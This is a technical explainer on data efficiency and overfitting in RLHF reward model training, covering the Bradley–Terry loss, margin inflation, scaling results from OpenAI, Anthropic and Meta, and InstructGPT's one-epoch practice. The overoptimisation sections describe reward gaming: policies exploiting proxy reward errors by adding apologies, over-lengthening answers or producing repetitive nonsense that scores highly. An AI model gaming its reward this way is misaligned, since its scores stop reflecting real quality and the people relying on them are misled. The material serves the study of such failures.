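# Data efficiency and overfitting in reward model training

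## How a reward model learns from comparisons, and what overfitting looks like

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tone. Someone who cannot define a good summary can usually pick the better of two. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and its scores then replace human judgements while the language model trains. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and some of them are wrong, so it matters how many a reward model needs and how much it learns from each.

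RLHF starts from a language model that already follows instructions reasonably well, usually because developers have trained it on written demonstrations. Three steps follow.

1. The model writes two or more responses to each of many prompts, and annotators mark which response they prefer. One prompt, two responses and a label make up a comparison.
2. Developers train the reward model to predict the labels.
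3. The language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy, writes fresh responses. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this recipe to build InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations, 33,000 for the comparisons and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

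Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes later training recipes, up to 2026, that have many more stages. These include training on rewards that a program can check (for maths or code) and merging several specialist models into one. Some of these recipes still use a reward model trained on preferences to judge qualities that no program can check.

### From a label to a score

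A reward model is usually a pretrained language model modified to output a single number, the score, instead of probabilities for the next token. A small linear layer computes the score from the model's internal representation at the last token of the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the usual range of sizes as 350 million to 70 billion parameters, with larger models generally doing better on new data.

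Lambert gives a typical comparison in *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the textbook. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light and "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first. The label doesn't show how much better that response is, and nobody has scored either one, but the reward model still has to score each response separately.

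The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects the two. It assumes that the chance of a judge preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 0.85 gives 70%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. People's preferences do not always fit the assumption, because a single number cannot capture every reason for preferring one answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation to a messier process, useful mainly because it leads to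 a simple loss.

To get that loss, call the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other the score margin, m. The model gives the observed label a probability of σ(m), and training minimises the average of

loss = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to differences between scores.

A gradient step is the small correction that training makes after processing an example. Suppose training could change the two scores directly. The slope of the loss is −(1 − σ(m)) for the preferred response's score and +(1 − σ(m)) for the other, so a step of size η raises the preferred score by η(1 − σ(m)) and lowers the other by the same amount. If both scores start at 0 and η is 1, the first step moves them to 0.5 and −0.5, and the second to about 0.77 and −0.77. Each step is smaller than the last because 1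 − σ(m) shrinks as the margin grows.

This factor is 0.5 for a tie and rises towards 1 for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round, so it is 0.95 at a margin of −3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* is therefore not quite right to describe it as a way of concentrating on hard examples, with the largest gradients on pairs whose scores are close. The misranked pairs include some that the model has yet to learn and some that the annotator labelled wrongly, and the loss does not distinguish between them.

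A real network scores every response with the same weights, so a training step that raises the score of one clear explanation of the sky also raises the scores of other clear explanations. This lets a reward model score responses that were not in its training data, but it also means that a mislabelled comparison can distort the scores of other responses.

### Why repeated passes inflate the margins

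The loss log(1 + e^(−m)) never reaches zero, and it keeps falling as the margin m grows, even after the model ranks a pair correctly and the ranking can't improve further. In the example above, with the same pair repeated, the margin is about 3 after ten steps and about 5.3 after a hundred.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved a general version of this for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. If some linear rule can get every training example right, no finite weights minimize the log-loss. Gradient descent then makes the weights grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, while their direction, which determines the predictions, converges. The theorem applies to the last layer of a reward model if the rest of the network stays fixed. Developers normally train the whole network, so the theorem suggests how a reward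 model will behave but doesn't prove it.

Inflating the margins lowers the loss on the training comparisons but can raise it on unseen ones. For example, suppose a reward model ranks 70 of 100 held-out pairs correctly, and every margin has the same size, positive for the 70 and negative for the 30.

| Size of every margin | Loss on a correct pair | Loss on a wrong pair | Average loss | Accuracy |
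|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.36 | 1.21 | 0.61 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.73 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 1.51 | 70% |

A model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.69. The second row is already worse than that, yet all three rank the same 70 pairs correctly. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the best margin is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, because at that margin it predicts 70%. On training pairs it has memorized, the model is right 100% of the time, and the best margin is infinite. Held-out loss can therefore rise from one epoch (a full pass over the training comparisons) to the next while held-out accuracy stays the same.

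Accuracy can even improve while the test loss gets worse. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained a 110-layer image classifier and tracked both measures on test images. While the test loss was rising, the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. The network picked the right class more often, but its predicted probabilities became less accurate. Dividing all the outputs by one constant, chosen on held-out data, can correct the probabilities. In the table above, dividing the margins of 5 by about 5.9 brings the loss back to 0.61 without changing any ranking.

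The table assumes that all margins grow together. In real data they may not, and then a rising loss can be harmful. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options, which can stand for three responses. Option 1 has a true score of 1 and the other two have 0. The data compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times but options 1 and 3 only once. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, option 3 wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, a model that fits the data fully will put option 3 infinitely far above option 1 because of one unlucky label. Dividing the scores by a constant does not fix this, because the order is wrong.

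Stopping early helps. Zhu and colleagues show that if all scores start equal, then after one gradient step each option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Option 1 will have around 460 more wins than losses, and option 3 can have at most one more, so option 1 scores higher whatever happened in the rare comparison. The scores are still crude, because option 2's many losses put it well below option 3, though the two are equally good. The example uses a lookup table, in which options share no parameters. In a reward model, the counterpart of option 3 is probably a rare feature, such as an unusual format found in a handful of comparisons.

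Zhu and colleagues also trained reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters on comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset, labeled by a larger reward model instead of people. Loss on held-out data began to rise after one or two epochs. The effect can be more severe in industry. In *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when it trained its reward models on the same data a second time. Lambert notes that most developers stop after one epoch for this reason.

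A reward model overfits when it improves on the training comparisons while getting worse on unseen ones from the same source. In mild overfitting, only the loss on those unseen comparisons gets worse, while in serious overfitting the model also starts ranking unseen pairs wrongly. Telling the two apart requires both the loss and the accuracy.

### Why a perfect reward model would not score 100%

Errors in the test labels limit how high a reward model's held-out accuracy can go. The annotators who label the test pairs make mistakes, guess and disagree with each other, and when a label is wrong, a correct prediction counts as an error.

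The rate at which annotators agree gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose each of two annotators independently gives the "right" label with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1−q)². If they agree on 73% of pairs, q is about 0.84, so a perfect reward model would match a single annotator's labels about 84% of the time. If an imperfect model picks the right response with probability a, and its mistakes are independent of the annotator's, its measured accuracy is aq + (1−a)(1−q). With q = 0.84, a measured accuracy of 72% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 82%.

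The calculation treats all pairs as equally hard, which gives the highest ceiling. If annotators instead always agreed on 46% of pairs and tossed a coin on the rest, they would still agree 73% of the time, but no model could match more than 73% of the labels. In real data, some pairs are obvious and others are close to a toss-up, so the ceiling should fall between the two figures. If all the annotators favour long answers, they will agree more often, and a reward model that has learned the same preference will look more accurate than it is.

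The accuracy ceiling depends on the set of labels, so accuracies on different test sets are hard to compare. *DualEval* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, compared two reward models with real human votes, excluding ties. The better one agreed with the human vote on 87.5% of maths pairs, 74% of coding pairs and 71.5% of miscellaneous pairs. The weaker one ranged from 57% on coding to 71% on maths. Each figure comes from 120 to 376 pairs, so it could be off by a few points by chance. The larger differences between subjects are probably real, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the coding votes were noisier or the reward models were worse at judging code.

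A reward model needs more comparisons when some training labels are wrong, but with enough comparisons the errors can partly average out. More training data does not raise the ceiling that wrong test labels put on measured accuracy.

### Overfitting and overoptimisation

A reward model can do well on unseen comparisons and still be a poor training target for a policy. This can lead to overoptimisation, where training pushes the policy so far towards the reward model's scores that the true quality of its responses stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes the two problems by what is being measured. Overfitting appears as a gap in performance between two sets of examples of the same task, whereas in overoptimisation the policy does get better at earning a high score, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality.

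*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. This flaw might barely reduce accuracy on ordinary comparisons if few responses contain apologies. But reinforcement learning trains a language model to produce whatever raises the score, so apologies can become common in its responses.

Part of the shortfall is statistical. Suppose the reward model's score equals true quality plus independent noise. Choosing the highest-scoring response selects for both, in proportion to how much each varies. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, only half of the gain in score is a gain in quality. Quality still rises here, but more slowly than the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) argue in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that an actual decline in quality requires another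 cause, most likely that the policy writes responses unlike those in the comparisons. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may have learned that longer is always better, and the policy will eventually write answers too long for that to hold.

Overfitting can contribute to overoptimisation, because a reward model that has memorised chance patterns in its training set has more errors for the policy to exploit. But a reward model that hasn't overfitted can still be overoptimised, because all the annotators may share a fault that more comparisons of the same kind won't correct.

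Terminology varies across the literature. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses "over-optimization" to describe a reward model whose predicted preferences move towards 100%. This is margin inflation and doesn't involve a policy.

### Measuring how far a policy has gone, and how good it still is

To study overoptimisation, researchers need a way of applying pressure, a measure of how much they have applied, and a measure of true quality.

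The simplest way to apply pressure is best-of-N. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one is the answer. The policy's weights don't change, and N = 1 is the same as sampling from the policy directly. Only the order of the scores matters, so if all margins grow by the same factor, best-of-N still picks the same responses.

The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For each response that the new policy writes, take the logarithm of how much more probable it is under the new policy than under the original one, and average over responses. The result is zero if the two policies are identical. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues use the formula

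KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

which gives about 0.6 for N = 4, 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. In reinforcement learning the distance grows as training goes on, and developers often subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence, from the reward to hold the policy back. The scale of the scores does matter there: doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

Measuring true quality by asking people to judge responses at every stage of every experiment would be far too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model instead. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its scores as true quality. They sampled pairs of responses from a policy and labelled the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. This gave them 100,000 comparisons, of which they held back a tenth for testing. They used the rest to train smaller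 reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with both the proxy and gold models.

The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. For best-of-N the gold score followed a simple curve. With d for the square root of the KL divergence,

gold score = d(α − βd).

In this formula α is the initial rate of improvement, and β (unrelated to the penalty above) describes how quickly errors reduce that rate as d grows. The peak is at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, and it held. For reinforcement learning the best fit was d(α − β log d).

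Heavy overoptimisation can produce absurd text. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) shows a heavily overoptimised model's response to a request for an example of a company that gives back to the community. The response names no company and keeps repeating itself about ensuring compliance, integrity and trust. The proxy gave it 7.1 and the gold model gave it −0.9.

It is less clear whether held-out loss can predict this in advance. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. But in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the model with the highest held-out loss in a group of small reward models was not overoptimised, while some with lower loss were. The losses in that group were close together, so both findings can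 be true. A large difference in loss probably predicts how well reward models withstand optimisation, though a small one may not.

The main weakness of a gold reward model is that it only approximates human judgement. If it scores long answers too highly, then long answers count as good ones for the whole experiment, and a proxy that learns the same fault is counted as accurate. Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves out the gap between the labels and what people actually want. They also point out that reward models tend to resemble one another. Their gold model and proxies were all derived from GPT-3, so a proxy may learn more easily from the gold model's labels than from those of contractors.

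A different approach keeps human labels. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that Anthropic split its comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one of the models. When the two models' scores diverge, the policy is exploiting something specific to one half of the data. The method cannot detect a fault that both halves contain.

The gold model's labels are also unusually clean. Gao and colleagues always labeled the response with the higher gold score as the winner, however small the difference, so annotators never disagree and a reward model could in principle reach 100% accuracy. They had tried sampling labels from the gold model's probabilities, but found the results noisier. Zhu and colleagues did sample labels this way, which makes the labels for close comparisons uncertain again but doesn't reproduce the habits and misunderstandings of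 real annotators.

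## Accuracy against the number of comparisons: OpenAI's summaries and Anthropic's assistant, 2020–2022

OpenAI in 2020 and Anthropic in 2022 made the first measurements of how a reward model's accuracy grows with the number of comparisons. Their models are old, but people labeled both the training and test data, whereas many later experiments use a simulated judge. Both found that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, gaining about one percentage point with each doubling.

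### What a doubling adds

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. Hired labellers read a post and picked the better of two summaries, which produced 64,832 comparisons. The team trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised held-out accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8.

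Three doublings, from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, raise accuracy by about 3.3 points. Each doubling gives the same improvement, but the first requires 8,000 new labels and the last requires 32,000. Labellers spent thousands of hours producing the training set.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic studied a general assistant instead of a summariser. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, that offered two responses at every turn. For the helpfulness data, the workers asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful response. The main dataset held about 96,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

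For reward models trained on the helpfulness data alone, Bai and colleagues fitted this formula:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000).

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 80,000 comparisons, would therefore rank 72% of unseen pairs correctly. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but it is almost certainly e, because log(64) is about 4.2 elsewhere in the paper. Doubling D then adds 0.015 × 0.693, or about 1.0 percentage point, and multiplying D by ten adds 0.015 × 2.303, or about 3.5 percentage points. The table also shows the results for base 10.

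| Change | OpenAI, summaries | Anthropic, helpfulness (natural log) | Anthropic, helpfulness (if base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the comparisons | +1.1 points | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Ten times the comparisons | +3.7 | +3.5 | +1.5 |
| Twice the parameters | +1.8 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Ten times the parameters | +6.0 | +1.6 | +0.7 |

With natural logarithms, the two groups' results agree closely on the effect of more data but not on the effect of model size. Doubling the comparisons improves accuracy about as much as making the model 1.5 times larger in OpenAI's results and 4.4 times larger in Anthropic's. A developer choosing between paying for labels and paying for computing power would reach opposite conclusions from the two sets of results.

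OpenAI's team measured the effect of data by training models on datasets of different sizes, while Anthropic's used the learning curve of a single training run. Anthropic's model trained on each comparison only once, so its accuracy after 20,000 comparisons approximates that of a model whose whole dataset is 20,000 comparisons. But Anthropic kept the learning rate (the size of the training steps) fixed, and developers usually reduce it towards the end of training. The accuracies along the curve are therefore probably a little lower than separately trained models would reach.

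Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but a logarithm has no upper limit, so neither trend can continue forever. Anthropic's formula implies that a 100-billion-parameter model would need about 17 million comparisons to reach 80% accuracy, roughly 200 times as many as were used to fit the formula. A later experiment, WorldPM, used close to that number, with 15 million pairs.

Accuracy probably levels off well below 100% because people disagree about which summary is better. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons, which implies a maximum accuracy between 72% and 83% by the earlier calculation for noisy test labels. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all the data was approaching the accuracy of a single labeller. It could still exceed that level, because a model trained on many people's judgements can average out their individual errors.

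Labelling each pair several times would also average out labelling mistakes. On comparisons that several people had labelled, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with OpenAI's researchers from 72% to 77%. But with three labels per pair, the same money buys a third as many pairs, which would lower accuracy by about 1.7 points at 1.1 points per doubling. The team usually bought one label per pair. They also tried removing doubtful labels, which generally made the reward model worse. Low-confidence labels were less useful for training than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the labellers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

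### Where the trend breaks down

Anthropic's formula describes only the helpfulness data. When Bai and colleagues trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data together, accuracy still rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, but less regularly. They think the trend was less regular because the attempts to provoke the model are a distinct kind of data.

The formula failed more clearly on OpenAI's summaries. Anthropic trained its own reward models on them and found a fairly sudden change in behaviour between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. Bai and colleagues suggest the change may be linked to the 6-billion-parameter model that wrote the summaries. OpenAI's figure of 1.8 points per doubling of model size covers the same range, so it may average over a jump.

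Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) described an open reproduction in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They trained reward models of about 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,858 of OpenAI's public comparisons. Accuracy rose with model size, but three sizes are too few to show whether it jumped or climbed steadily.

The validation comparisons also differ from the training ones. Summaries came from many sources, including several versions of the policy, with 47 different pairings of sources in the training set and 241 in the validation set. Validation accuracy therefore partly measures how well a reward model generalizes to unfamiliar summaries, and a gap between training and validation accuracy on this dataset isn't necessarily due to overfitting.

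Average accuracy can also hide a specific fault, such as the bias towards longer summaries that OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model had learned. In one test, labellers made small edits to improve summaries. The reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people preferred it (84.1%). When the improvement made the summary shorter, however, the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

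The largest complication is that comparisons get harder as the assistant improves. Anthropic collected its data in three stages:

- The initial assistant wrote the responses.
- An early reward model picked the best of several responses, most often 16.
- Policies trained with RLHF wrote the responses, with updates roughly every week.

One reward model, trained on data from all three stages, was right on 74% of held-out comparisons from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. According to the formula, making up that seven-point drop by adding data would take about a hundred times as many comparisons.

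Yet the harder comparisons were more useful. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on 44,000 comparisons from the first stage and another on about 15,000 from each of the three stages, then trained a policy against each reward model. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixed data, though the datasets were the same size and the training settings were identical. This is probably because RLHF moves a policy towards better responses, and the initial assistant rarely produced pairs in which both responses were good. The formula doesn't account for this difference, because D is only the number of comparisons.

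### Borrowing preferences from forum votes

Another reason to be careful with D is that Anthropic's reward models had already trained on several million other preferences, which cost almost nothing to collect, before they trained on any of these comparisons. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced this extra stage, called preference model pretraining, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* to reduce the number of human labels needed.

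The pairs came from three public sources. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, supplied 5.8 million. Each answer got a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded, with an extra point if the person who asked had accepted it. An answer with seven upvotes scored 3, or 4 if accepted. Each pair consisted of two answers to the same question with different scores. Reddit supplied 1.1 million pairs of comments with different numbers of votes. Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism, with the restored text counted as better.

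After this stage, the team fine-tuned the models on small datasets for seven tasks: OpenAI's summary comparisons, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, and five sets of moral questions. With only 500 fine-tuning pairs, pretraining on the mixture clearly improved average accuracy for models above about a billion parameters, but it didn't appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still benefited, though less. One would expect this if models learn general things about good answers from the forum data and could learn the same things from enough human labels. Only the summary comparisons closely resemble the data that developers collect for RLHF, so the average doesn't show how many fewer labels they would need to train an assistant.

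One of the two adjustments the method needed was to replace rankings with judgements of good and bad. If answer A beat answer B, the team made two training examples. In one, A tagged "good" should score above A tagged "bad", and in the other, B tagged "bad" should score above B tagged "good". This gave about 5 points more accuracy than ranked pairs after fine-tuning on 500 pairs, and about 2 points more after 5,000. Askell and colleagues suspected that a model trained on rankings has to unlearn part of the forum's order before it can learn a new one.

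An experiment tested the idea with 676 made-up symbols in a fixed order. Models first learned a scrambled version of the order, then the correct one. The more scrambled the first version was, the more examples a model needed later, and with enough scrambling it did worse than a model with no pretraining.

The other adjustment was to keep training the model to predict the text of the better answer, alongside the preference task. Without this, pretraining helped when there were few fine-tuning examples but eventually made results worse as the number of examples grew. This may be because a model trained only on preferences learns trivial cues, such as length or the frequency of certain words, that do not carry over to other tasks.

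Because of this pretraining, Anthropic's formula describes how much additional human comparisons help a model that has already learned a good deal about what people vote for. A model without this pretraining might gain more from its first few thousand comparisons.

### Past a million comparisons

Meta collected a much larger dataset for the chat models it released in 2023. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators produced 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches that grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. Meta trained reward models of several sizes on the growing dataset. Larger models were more accurate, and accuracy was still rising at the full dataset size.

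This extends the earlier trend to more than ten times as many comparisons. However, Meta added the batches in the order it collected them, so the larger datasets also contained newer responses. Some of the improvement may have come from training data that better matched the test comparisons, rather than from the larger quantity.

Meta's helpfulness reward model was right on 63.2% of Meta's own helpfulness test set, well below Anthropic's 72% despite the large amount of training data, mostly because Meta's test was harder. Meta's annotators had to choose a response even when they were unsure, and say how strongly they preferred it. The reward model was right on 80.7% of pairs where they called one response significantly better, but only on 54.7% where they called it negligibly better or were unsure. As Llama 2 improved, its responses became more alike and the share of near-ties rose sharply.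 Anthropic had left out comparisons where the worker expressed only the weakest preference, which made its test easier.

The same reward model scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. This is about what Anthropic's formula gives for 80,000 comparisons, though Meta had used far more data in total. The test sets may not be identical, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, it suggests that many comparisons of one assistant's responses add little when the task is to judge another's.

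Meta also tried to learn more from each label by using the strength of the preference. It changed the loss to

loss = −log σ(m − k),

where m is the score margin and k is larger for stronger preferences. In one version, k was 3 when a response was significantly better and 0 when the two were nearly equal. For the strongest preferences, training therefore keeps pushing hard until the scores are more than 3 apart.

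Average accuracy rose from 62.5% to 62.9% with this version, and to 63.0% with smaller values of k. By Anthropic's formula, gaining half a point through data alone would take about 40% more comparisons. The term also pushed scores towards two extremes, and Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta removed the term for the next generation because its benefit shrank as the data grew.

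Meta trained its Llama 2 reward models for one epoch, after finding in earlier experiments that longer training could lead to overfitting. OpenAI had also used one epoch for its summaries, and Anthropic had done the same for its assistant, explicitly to limit overfitting. The accuracy curves from all three therefore show the value of new comparisons, not of repeated ones. In earlier Anthropic work, however, Askell and colleagues fine-tuned for four epochs on the moral questions because that improved performance. The labels there may be more consistent than people's preferences between two responses, which would make repetition less risky.

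### Testing a policy with a second reward model

Meta argued that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model leads directly to a better chat model. However, the later paper *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that larger and more diverse datasets improve reward models, but that a larger reward model brings only modest gains when training a policy.

Policies can overoptimise even an accurate reward model, as OpenAI showed in 2020. It optimised summarisation policies to varying degrees against an early reward model and had people judge the results. The summaries improved with light optimisation but got worse with heavy optimisation, until the reward model's predictions were the opposite of people's preferences.

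Anthropic's split-data test, described earlier, needs no new human judgements. The team trains two reward models, A and B, each on one half of the comparisons, then trains the policy on A's scores alone. At intervals, the team scores the policy's responses with both models, subtracts each model's average score on a common set of held-out examples, and looks for the point where A's scores keep rising but B's fall behind.

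With reward models of 52 billion parameters, the two scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 reinforcement learning samples (not human comparisons). After that, A rated the policy higher than B did.

The gap comes from errors specific to A, including those caused by chance patterns and wrong labels in its half of the data. Those errors should shrink as the number of comparisons grows. Faults common to both halves may not shrink, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the test can miss them. The test also makes a reward model trained on the full dataset look slightly worse than it is, since A and B each get only half the comparisons.

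Anthropic repeated the test with models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and found that larger reward models were more robust to optimisation. When small policies were trained against equally small reward models, the 52-billion-parameter reward model eventually gave their outputs low scores. These experiments varied the size of the models but not the number of comparisons, so they don't show how much further a policy could safely be optimised with twice as many comparisons.

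Anthropic had crowdworkers compare versions of its final assistant from different points in training, and the improvement they saw was much smaller than the reward model had predicted. But the reward model's predictions were based on a fixed set of prompts, while the crowdworkers held their own conversations. When the reward model scored those conversations, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared, so the difference in prompts explained some of the apparent overoptimisation.

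## One pass over the data: the InstructGPT reward model

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all trained the reward models in the previous section for a single epoch. The usual reference for this practice is OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which reports that further passes made its reward model worse and that arranging the comparisons poorly caused overfitting within the first pass. Two years later, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proposed a theory of why further passes do harm and a training method meant to make them safe.

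### Thirty-six comparisons from one ranking

Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on 33,207 prompts. Customers of OpenAI's API had submitted 26,584 of them, and labellers wrote the rest. To collect comparisons faster, the team asked labellers to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Before the team dropped ties, the training set therefore held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

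The reward model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI used it for policies of every size, up to 175 billion. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable and it needed far more computing power.

OpenAI trained for one epoch with 64 prompts per step, which comes to about 520 steps. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but training for multiple epochs quickly led to overfitting, with "obvious deterioration in the validation loss". That quote is about loss and not accuracy, so on its own it leaves open that the model may have ranked responses just as well, but with inflated margins between their scores.

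The team also checked whether the reward model had overfitted to particular labellers. They split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating through all five. Accuracy was 72.4% on labellers from the training groups and 69.6% on those from the held-out group. Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the model had mostly learned preferences that the labellers shared. All the labellers had passed the same screening test, though, so a more varied group might have produced a larger gap.

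### Why shuffled pairs overfit within one pass

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They attributed this to the same responses recurring within the pass. With nine responses to a prompt, each response appears in eight comparisons, so one pass can update the model on it eight separate times.

*One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019), a paper on training language models, notes that training for E epochs is roughly equivalent to one pass over a shuffled dataset containing E copies of each example. One pass over shuffled comparisons from the rankings isn't quite the same as eight epochs, because each response is compared with a different one each time, but the network still processes the same text eight times.

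Comparing each response with several others also adds less information than the number of comparisons suggests. If a labeller ranks nine responses from A to I, the eight comparisons between neighbours (A over B, B over C and so on) fix the whole order, and the other 28 follow from them. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and about 18.5 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one order. The 36 labels therefore carry at most about half as much information as 36 independent ones. Once the model has memorised rough scores for the nine texts, it can get the remaining comparisons right without learning anything about what makes a response good. A single ranking mistake can also affect many labels. If a labeller accidentally puts the best response last, all eight of its comparisons have the wrong label.

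OpenAI's fix was to keep all the comparisons from a prompt together as a single batch element. The model scores each response once, and the loss for the prompt is the average over its pairs:

loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × (sum of log σ(m) over all pairs).

Each response is still in eight comparisons, but all eight affect its score in the same update. The model never trains on the prompt again after it has started to memorise the responses. If all nine scores start equal, the gradient pushes each score in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses, which is +8 for the top response, 0 for the middle one and −8 for the bottom one.

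The fix also saves computation. Processing 36 pairs separately means running the network on 72 responses, while the grouped version runs it on nine. In general, grouping reduces the number of responses processed by a factor of K − 1. Dividing by the number of pairs gives every prompt the same weight. Lambert points out that without this division, prompts with more responses would dominate the loss. A prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four.

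Ouyang and colleagues report that grouping greatly improved both validation accuracy and log-loss. The shuffled version therefore ranked more unseen pairs wrongly, as well as inflating the margins. The hidden repetition may not have been the only cause, because grouping also reduces the number of updates. With 64 comparisons per step, a shuffled pass would take between 3,000 and 19,000 steps instead of 520. The paper doesn't separate the two effects.

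### How general the one-epoch rule is

OpenAI had run into this problem earlier, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), when its researchers tried to make the reward model and the policy share one network. They had at most 60,000 samples for the reward model but 2 million episodes of reinforcement learning for the policy. Keeping the shared network good at both tasks would have taken many epochs on the same labels, which leads to overfitting, so they went back to two networks.

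The evidence for stopping after one epoch is mixed. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length bias in RLHF, trained reward models until accuracy on evaluation data stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs. In separate runs of five epochs, accuracy did not fall significantly. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) found that reward models had memorised most of their comparisons by the end of training, which is a reason for caution about repetition, but *RewardBench 2* found that two epochs can help. The safe number probably depends on model size, learning rate and the data, so one epoch is better understood as a cautious default than as a fixed rule.

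The rule also doesn't apply to the other stages of RLHF. OpenAI trained the InstructGPT model on written demonstrations for 16 epochs. Its validation loss began to rise after the first epoch, but further epochs improved the reward model's scores for its responses and people's ratings of them.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on long worked solutions. Repeating a small dataset worked better than a single pass over a larger one, even though the model was overfitting by standard measures. After 16 epochs, the model had memorised its training text almost perfectly, whether it was trained on 200 examples or 3,200. One explanation in the paper is that repetition brings out abilities the pretrained model already has.

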